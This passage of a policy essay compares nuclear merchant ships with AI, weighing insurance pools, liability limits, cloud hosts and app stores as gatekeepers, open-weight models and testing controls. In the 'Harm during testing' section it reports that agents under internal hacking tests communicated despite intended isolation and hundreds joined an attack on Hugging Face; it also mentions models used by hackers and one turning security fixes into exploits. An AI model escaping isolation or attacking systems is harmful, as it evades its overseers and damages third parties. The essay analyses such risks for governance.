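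Trout's most ambitious claim is that insurers would supervise AI developers. They would study how accidents could happen, inspect developers, pay for research and lobby for stricter rules, because each could reduce their losses. Insurers normally hesitate to do this, since competitors benefit from their research and customers dislike intrusive advice. Trout thinks these obstacles would disappear for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not be competing, and customers could not leave.

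American nuclear insurance supports this. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover, and its engineers regularly inspect power stations and share recommendations. Power station owners also run a mutual insurer, whose members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections. Trout describes a case in which a company did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

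Trout wants the government to cover risks too large for any private insurer. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that developers pay the government a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk they create, and that some of the money support safety research. The guarantee for *Otto Hahn* was different because the government that gave it also owned the ship's operator. A fee that rises with the risk would give a private developer a reason to be careful, if the experts' estimates were roughly right.

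The European Parliament had recommended a more modest version in 2020. Operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. Limits that low would have been easy to insure but would have covered little of the damage from a catastrophe. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal.

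### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers have more AI claims to study every year, but most don't help them estimate the risk of a catastrophe. A study by the broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025 and by 137% in the last year, so about two-thirds of the increase came in 2025. Many of the cases concern patents, copyright or privacy, and insurers can learn almost nothing from them about the chance that an agent will disable a power grid.

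Trout accepts that past claims will not be enough and expects insurers to model the causes of accidents, as nuclear insurers do. This is harder for AI, because a developer may replace its model within months and nobody has a reliable list of the ways a general-purpose model could go wrong.

A flaw in one reactor design could affect every ship in a fleet built around it. Similarly, a single flaw in a popular AI model could cause thousands of losses at once, which Lyons calls a genuine underwriting problem.

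*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a scheme that sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly people must respond, which helps to show where private insurance might work. Private insurers do best with simple risks, in which the victims and losses are easy to identify. A chatbot's false answer to a customer is often a risk of this kind. A nuclear power accident is also fairly simple in this scheme, although its effects last for years and its cost may require state support. Complex risks, such as a financial crisis or an attack on several countries' infrastructure, are much less suitable for private insurance because governments respond to them politically and often act alone.

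If this is right, nuclear power is a less helpful precedent than Trout suggests. After a reactor accident, investigators know which reactor failed and can measure where the radiation went, but after an AI-assisted cyberattack they may not know which model the attackers used or whether the attack could have succeeded without it.

Liability and insurance are harder to settle when AI harm crosses borders. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient given dangerous advice might be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Courts in the two countries could apply different laws and award very different sums, and the local company may have no cover if its country's insurance market is weak. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should guarantee a private technology that, unlike vaccines,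 does not clearly provide a public good. A Trout-style scheme in the United States would leave most of these problems unsolved unless its guarantee covered foreign victims, as *Savannah*'s did.

### Whether insurers would inspect

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of whether insurers can supervise their customers, and its record is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied the market, argue that this record gives little reason to rely on insurers for AI safety. For years insurers based cyber policies largely on short questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Insurers had little evidence about which security measures prevented losses, and a strict insurer risked losing customers to a less demanding competitor.

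Insurers also found it hard to learn what had gone wrong in an attack, because lawyers often ran the investigations and discouraged written reports, which a victim's opponents might use in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods report this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches. Lawyers could do the same after an AI accident, particularly when a developer faces a suit like California's.

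Cyber insurers did tighten their requirements after ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. By the end of 2021, cyber insurance prices in the United States had more than doubled in a year, and many insurers had begun to require backups and a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can therefore impose useful conditions when they lose enough money and know a measure that works. Knowing what works is a problem for AI. Kenneally told Hinton that ordinary cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents.

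Trout could reasonably reply that cyber insurers failed because they competed for customers who did not have to buy insurance. A compulsory pool would avoid this problem, but lawyers could still hide the causes of accidents unless the law also required developers to share their findings with the insurer. A pool without competitors might also become slow or overcharge.

The nuclear institute's success also depended on its members' willingness to cooperate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies knew that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. They mostly served separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers have some of the same interest in cooperating, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Government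 pressure could push them to cooperate, as Trout recommends, but the scheme would then depend on the public supervision that insurers were supposed to supplement.

### Whether a limit on liability weakens care

Trout argues that a legal limit on liability would put more money at risk if it were well above the value of everything the developer owns and insurance were compulsory. A developer without insurance already cannot pay more than it owns. This responds to the concern that a limit may make developers less careful, because they would not pay for damage above it.

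The following example tests this. Suppose that a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that it could halve the chance by spending $30 million a year on safety. The spending is worthwhile for society because it prevents $50 million of expected damage a year. The table shows how much the developer would save if an insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims:

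| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the safety work | Worth $30 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance, same price for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Price based on risk, $20 billion limit | $10 million | No |
| Price based on risk, $100 billion limit | $50 million | Yes |

In this example, the limit would have to be at least $60 billion before the price alone gave the developer enough reason to act. That is nearly four times the total cover for an American nuclear power accident and 200 times the cover that OpenAI reportedly arranged. Trout suggests that raising a limit far beyond $200 billion would not lead to more care, which fits the example. Private insurers could not provide anything close to $60 billion, so the government or the other developers would have to supply most of it and charge according to risk.

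The second row is the most worrying. A developer that pays the same premium however it behaves has less reason to be careful than one with no insurance. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, which cyber insurers struggled to do.

An insurer can also refuse cover until the developer does the safety work. Nuclear insurers inspect plants even though they now cover at most $500 million of losses per site, so a fairly small policy can support real supervision when experts agree on what to look for.

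The example may exaggerate the problem for the richest developers. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so it had much more than $10 billion to lose. But much of that value depends on future sales and could vanish after a disaster, when victims would need the money. Smaller companies have less to lose. Character.AI, the company in the Florida suicide case, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Kahn. Insurance can still compensate victims if a company runs out of money.

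Kierans and colleagues see some value in liability limits as a reward, although a limit does not reduce the damage above it. A government could offer a limit only to developers certified by a federal body, which would give companies a reason to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily.

### Why an exclusion seldom stops deployment

A company whose insurer excludes AI can normally keep using it, but the company pays for any damage itself. The exclusion becomes a barrier when someone else requires proof of insurance, as port states do with oil tankers.

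After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from commercial property policies. People could still own and use office towers, but banks often refused to lend for new ones without terrorism cover, and some projects stalled. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer the cover and promised to pay most of the cost of a very large attack. Without the lenders' demands, the exclusions would have put much less pressure on Congress to act.

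For AI, customers are the most likely to make such demands. Suppose a small company wants to sell a hospital an AI agent that schedules operations, and the hospital requires its suppliers to have $5 million of professional liability insurance. If the company's insurer adds an exclusion like Berkley's, the company may lose the contract unless it buys a specialist policy and passes the tests that come with it, which would make the insurer a gatekeeper.

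OpenAI or Google can usually refuse a demand for insurance or promise to pay from its own funds. Exclusions therefore mostly affect small suppliers and ordinary businesses that use AI. The companies training the most powerful models can do without the insurance, even though they are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A law could require developers to carry insurance before they release the most capable models or test them with internet access. The largest developers could probably comply quickly if the law required only a few hundred million dollars of cover, and insurers would start to learn what to inspect. But if it required $60 billion before a public guarantee existed, no developer could buy the policy, and the law would in effect ban the models.

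## Where the comparison between ships and AI fails

Of the four nuclear merchant ships, only *Mutsu* lost most of its working life because a harbour was closed to it, and that happened after a real fault. Four ships are a very small sample for predicting anything about AI. Researchers have collected other cases of abandoned technologies, and their work gives some idea of how much we can infer from a single case.

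### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Some cost too much or duplicated something that already worked, which is roughly what happened to nuclear merchant ships. Treaties, public pressure or feuds inside a government stopped others. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A shipowner waiting for a government to answer a draft port agreement was in a similar position, since doubt about permission can deter an investor just as a refusal can.

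Maas warns that people forget technologies nobody built and so underestimate how often restraint succeeds. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. American auditors and British officials recorded the high costs of nuclear ships while the outcome was still open, so the evidence for the cost explanation did not come from hindsight.

A technology can be worth a great deal and still not go ahead. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, estimates that geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) could bring benefits of at least $1 trillion a year for no more than $10 billion, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even research into it. The main doubt about this example, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether any single company or government could have collected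 those gains. An AI developer expects to collect much of its model's value from paying customers, so it has more reason to resist attempts to stop it.

These cases also share a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately looks for technologies that somebody held back from because of harm to others. Suppose regulators or insurers obstructed 20 technologies and 5 disappeared. A researcher who studied only those 5 would find obstruction every time and might conclude that it always ends a technology, although the other 15 survived. Oil tankers are a useful check because they faced strict controls and kept trading. AI Impacts also lists fracking and genetically modified organisms, which only some countries rejected. These cases allow a fairer comparison, because the technology is the same in each country and the rules differ.

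*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers bombs, arms treaties, the IAEA and power stations, but not merchant ships. Critics of such comparisons say that AI is software, changes quickly, has countless uses and belongs mostly to private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This standard is sensible for ships too, provided that someone works through the differences.

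Some differences between nuclear merchant ships and AI make restraint harder for AI from the start. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to one institution or repelled the public. Nuclear merchant ships had most of these features. AI has them weakly or not at all. Developers, for example, already sell their models to millions of people.

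### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when the law should use gatekeepers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, discussed penalties for private parties who could disrupt somebody else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions, which amount to these:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty would deter the wrongdoer directly.
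2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. The law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, such as honest clients who have to put up with extra checks. He had fraud in mind, and the lawyers and accountants who could refuse to help with it. Running a nuclear ship was legal, and so is training an AI model, so "misconduct" here has to mean exposing other people to a serious risk without taking enough care. With that adjustment, the conditions apply roughly as follows:

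| Gatekeeper | Are direct penalties too weak? | Own reason to refuse | Where a refused party can go | Ability to detect the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | Yes, few shipowners could pay for a major reactor accident | Strong, because local people bear the risk | Other ports, but not with the same cargo | Fair, if experts have months to study one ship |
| Marine insurers | Yes, for the same reason | Strong, because they would pay the claims | A government willing to give a guarantee | Poor, because so few nuclear ships have sailed |
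| Cloud hosts | Yes, for a catastrophe | Weak, because developers are large customers | Another host, or the developer's own data centre | Good for the size of a training run, poor for a model's abilities |
| App stores | Less often, because large developers can pay fines | Mixed, because they value both their reputation and their commission | A website | Good for offensive images, poor for dangerous abilities |
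| AI insurers | Yes, for a catastrophe | Strong reason to exclude the risk, weaker reason to inspect | No insurance at all, unless a law or customer requires it | Poor for catastrophes, better for everyday failures |

Ports and marine insurers stood to lose from an accident, so nobody had to order them to be careful. Cloud hosts would usually need a legal duty to refuse an AI developer, because they would lose that developer's business.

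The column on where a refused party can go matters most. Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that how well gatekeeping works against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers. A ship on a fixed route needs permission from the ports at both ends, so if each port refuses a risky ship nine times in ten, the ship gets both permissions only 1% of the time. A developer needs only one host, and if ten hosts each refuse it nine times in ten, it still finds a willing one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These calculations assume independent decisions, which is unrealistic because gatekeepers watch one another. Even so, a developer's position improves with each extra host unless one law binds them all, whereas extra ports on a route made a nuclear ship's position worse.

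Zittrain also describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what the client does. An official checking a tanker's insurance certificate is a bouncer, while the engineers who inspect American nuclear power stations for insurers are chaperones. A cloud host could be a good bouncer if somebody else issued a reliable certificate, but hosts don't know their customers' models well enough to act as chaperones, which is what judging a new model requires.

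### Models that anyone can copy

A port could keep *Otto Hahn* out because it was a single ship. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no gatekeeper can collect the copies. Music and film companies had a similar problem with file-sharing software. In 2005 they won a US Supreme Court case against the distributor Grokster, but Zittrain notes that the ruling had no practical effect on how people spread and used such software. Newer programs often had no central website for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to ask programmers to build in a way of recalling the software. This would hardly work for weights that strangers can edit, so the important decision is whether to publish them.

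Withholding the best models delays public access to their abilities only briefly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The gap is wider on hacking, at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

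*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

If these gaps persist, controls on closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly three to ten months. Britain asks for 12 months' notice of a nuclear ship, longer than any of these estimates. A delay of a few months still has some value, because software companies that get a strong closed model first can use the interval to find and repair their own flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser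 into working attacks before users received the fixes.

Chinese open-weight models are also spreading among American companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

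Defenders of cloud controls can reply that large models need large machines, whoever owns the weights. This is true up to a point. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The hardware needed to run one copy works out roughly like this:

- 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each = 1,400 gigabytes
- 1,400 ÷ 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 chip = 18 chips
- Three servers with eight chips each, at $2 per chip per hour = $48 an hour

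Few people have such equipment at home, but a small company or a criminal gang could rent it and would look like any other modest customer. The American rule on remote access applies only above about 760 of these chips. Serving millions of people takes far more hardware, so hosts could limit mass use of an open-weight model, but they could do much less about a group that needs only one copy.

Training a new leading model is easier to control than running a finished one, because it takes far more chips. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent innovation much more easily than the spread of something that already exists. Hatz reports a similar conclusion from work on computing hardware. Chips are physical objects that few companies make, which gives governments some of the control they have over uranium, but nothing in nuclear technology corresponds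 to publishing a model's weights.

Nuclear controls could also be useful without being perfect. AI Impacts points out that two power stations are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a rule that blocks most stations removes most of the danger. But a single very powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case a control that failed even once could be inadequate.

### Harm during testing

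App stores and most customers encounter a model only when its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the agents had not been released, app stores had no reason to review them and there were no customers to ask for proof of insurance. If a developer rents its machines, the host might notice unusual traffic, but it would not normally read what the developer's programs were sending.

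*Mutsu* also failed during a trial, but its operators had first taken it far out to sea. An AI developer can get the same kind of distance by running its trials on machines with no route to the internet, provided the isolation works.

Keeping a technology off the market may also do less to slow AI development than it did to slow nuclear technology. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power stations were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn from building. Nuclear shipbuilders had hardly begun to learn this way. An AI developer that could not release its models would lose income and feedback from users, but it could keep training new models as long as investors were willing to pay, and could use them inside the company. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on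 deployment would hold back dangerous systems, partly because the line between testing and deployment is unclear.

Regulators could put the checkpoint earlier. A nuclear ship needed permission to start its reactor before it needed permission to enter a foreign port. A law could similarly require a developer to get approval before testing hacking agents. A cloud host could also allow such tests only on machines disconnected from outside networks, and check that nobody reconnected them. Its staff could do this without understanding the model. If a developer had its own data centre, a government would have to send inspectors.

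### What a refusal costs

Ports could refuse nuclear ships with little loss because oil-fired ships were available. A hospital or software company that had to give up AI altogether might have no such substitute. When Italy banned ChatGPT, people looked for ways around the ban within days.

Refusing one AI model takes much less away from users than refusing all of them. Mozilla reports that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla promotes open software, but the scores come from an outside tester. When rivals are this close, a government or host could reject one model and its users would be nearly as well off with another.

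Whether that would make anyone safer depends on the reason for the refusal. If one developer has been careless, its customers can move to a more careful competitor. But if every leading model can help a hacker, the replacement is about as dangerous as the original, and a refusal would have to cover them all. The loss would then be much closer to that of going without AI.

Agencies have kept out technologies worth many billions of dollars. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because people blame regulators who approve something that goes badly, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them responsible for refusing something good. An AI regulator might develop the same bias. A cloud host would more likely refuse too few developers, because it loses revenue whenever it turns one away.

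### Models that change faster than certificates

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can follow. Britain's 41-year delay in adopting the safety code for nuclear ships did little harm, because almost nobody was building them.

A one-year delay matters much more for AI than for ships. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's trend fitted to METR's data shows this length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, while METR's own estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months. Between yearly audits, task length would grow by a factor of about 4.5 at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one. An auditor who approved safeguards for a model that could handle three-hour tasks might find, a year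 later, a model that could handle tasks of 14 to 30 hours.

However, much of this progress comes from new models, and regulators could require a new certificate for each one, as they would for a new ship. They could also make certificates expire sooner. SOLAS limits a nuclear ship's safety certificate to 12 months, and the technical tests for AIUC-1 are already quarterly. Frequent testing would be expensive and would favour large developers that can employ permanent staff for it. It would also miss changes that users make to open-weight models after downloading them.

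### Tracing the harm

Harm from AI is also harder to trace than radiation from a ship in harbour, because the victims of an attack may never learn which model the attackers used or where they ran it.

The difficulty of tracing AI harms weakens Kraakman's approach, because a penalty for careless gatekeepers works only if somebody can connect the harm to the gatekeeper. Suppose a host earns $10 million from a customer it ought to refuse, and investigators would trace the customer's attacks to the host one time in twenty. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to give the host a financial reason to refuse.

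Incidents involving closed models can be easier to investigate, since the company that runs the model can keep a record of every request and answer. Anthropic could read the instructions that the hackers it banned in 2025 had given its model, and METR could work out how OpenAI's agents had cooperated. A reactor wrecked on the seabed would probably have left investigators with less evidence. But if criminals run an open-weight model themselves, they control the records and have good reason to delete them.

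### Governments that want to lead

No government in the 1960s believed that its security depended on nuclear cargo ships. The American and Soviet navies already had nuclear submarines, and a port that refused a merchant ship did not weaken either navy.

Governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. Hatz describes research that treats the competition as a mixture of an arms race and a patent race. It finds that spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and that the competition is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched.

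Rival governments may also suspect the motives behind a safety rule. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Chinese government could easily see safety conditions set by American cloud companies the same way.

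Rivalry can create controls as well as prevent them. Competition with China, for example, produced the American rule on remote access to chips, although that rule involves no test of whether a model is safe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. They might not have agreed if each had still hoped to win outright.

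A government can also act without waiting for its rivals to agree. The EU can set conditions for AI companies that want European customers, just as port states set conditions for ships in their own harbours. These conditions would not protect Europeans from a model run outside the EU, but they would give developers with a large European business a reason to comply.

### The cost of keeping out something useful

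A gatekeeper can also make the opposite mistake of blocking a technology worth having. This mistake is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited.

Nuclear ships might have reduced carbon emissions. IMO estimated that shipping emitted about 1.06 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018, nearly 3% of the world total, whereas a reactor emits none while it runs. A generous estimate of what the ships could have saved assumes that the 280 ships forecast in Japan were all built to Higson's design for a fast container ship:

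- An oil-fired ship of that power would burn 640 tons a day for about 256 days, or 164,000 tons of oil a year.
- Each ton of oil produces about 3.1 tons of carbon dioxide, which makes 510,000 tons a year.
- Owners of oil-fired ships would probably have sailed at 24 knots instead of 30, which cuts emissions for the same cargo by about 36%, to 326,000 tons.
- For 280 ships, that comes to about 91 million tons a year.

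This is nearly 9% of shipping's emissions in 2018. The true saving would have been smaller, because few of the 280 ships would have been so powerful.

At an illustrative $100 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide, the saving would be worth about $9 billion a year. Using the earlier example of a $10 billion reactor accident, with a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each ship, the expected accident damage from 280 ships would be between $28 million and $2.8 billion a year. Even at the higher figure, the ships would have prevented more damage than they caused, though this leaves out radioactive waste and the extra cost of building and running them.

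Cost did more than refused access to stop the ships, so ports and insurers don't deserve most of the blame for those emissions. Oil was cheap partly because nobody had to pay for the damage its carbon did. At $100 a ton, the avoided carbon would be worth about $33 million a year for each ship. After adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than the $3.5 million a year the ship would have saved on fuel in 1971 with oil at $30 a ton. But officials in the 1960s and 1970s did not consider climate change when deciding whether to admit a ship. A gatekeeper judging an AI model could similarly miss a benefit that nobody has thought of yet.

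The evidence from reactors on land is stronger because many countries had a real choice. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, by resisting nuclear power. AI Impacts openly criticizes present nuclear safety rules, and such estimates depend heavily on which power stations the reactors would replace. Replacing coal saves far more lives than replacing wind or solar, because coal smoke kills people.

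Unclear test results are a good reason to delay releasing an open-weight model, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back. However, refusals tend to last, which weakens the argument for waiting. New Zealand's ban on nuclear-powered ships dates from 1987 and is still in force. One safeguard would be to make a refusal expire after six months unless the gatekeeper renewed it with new evidence.
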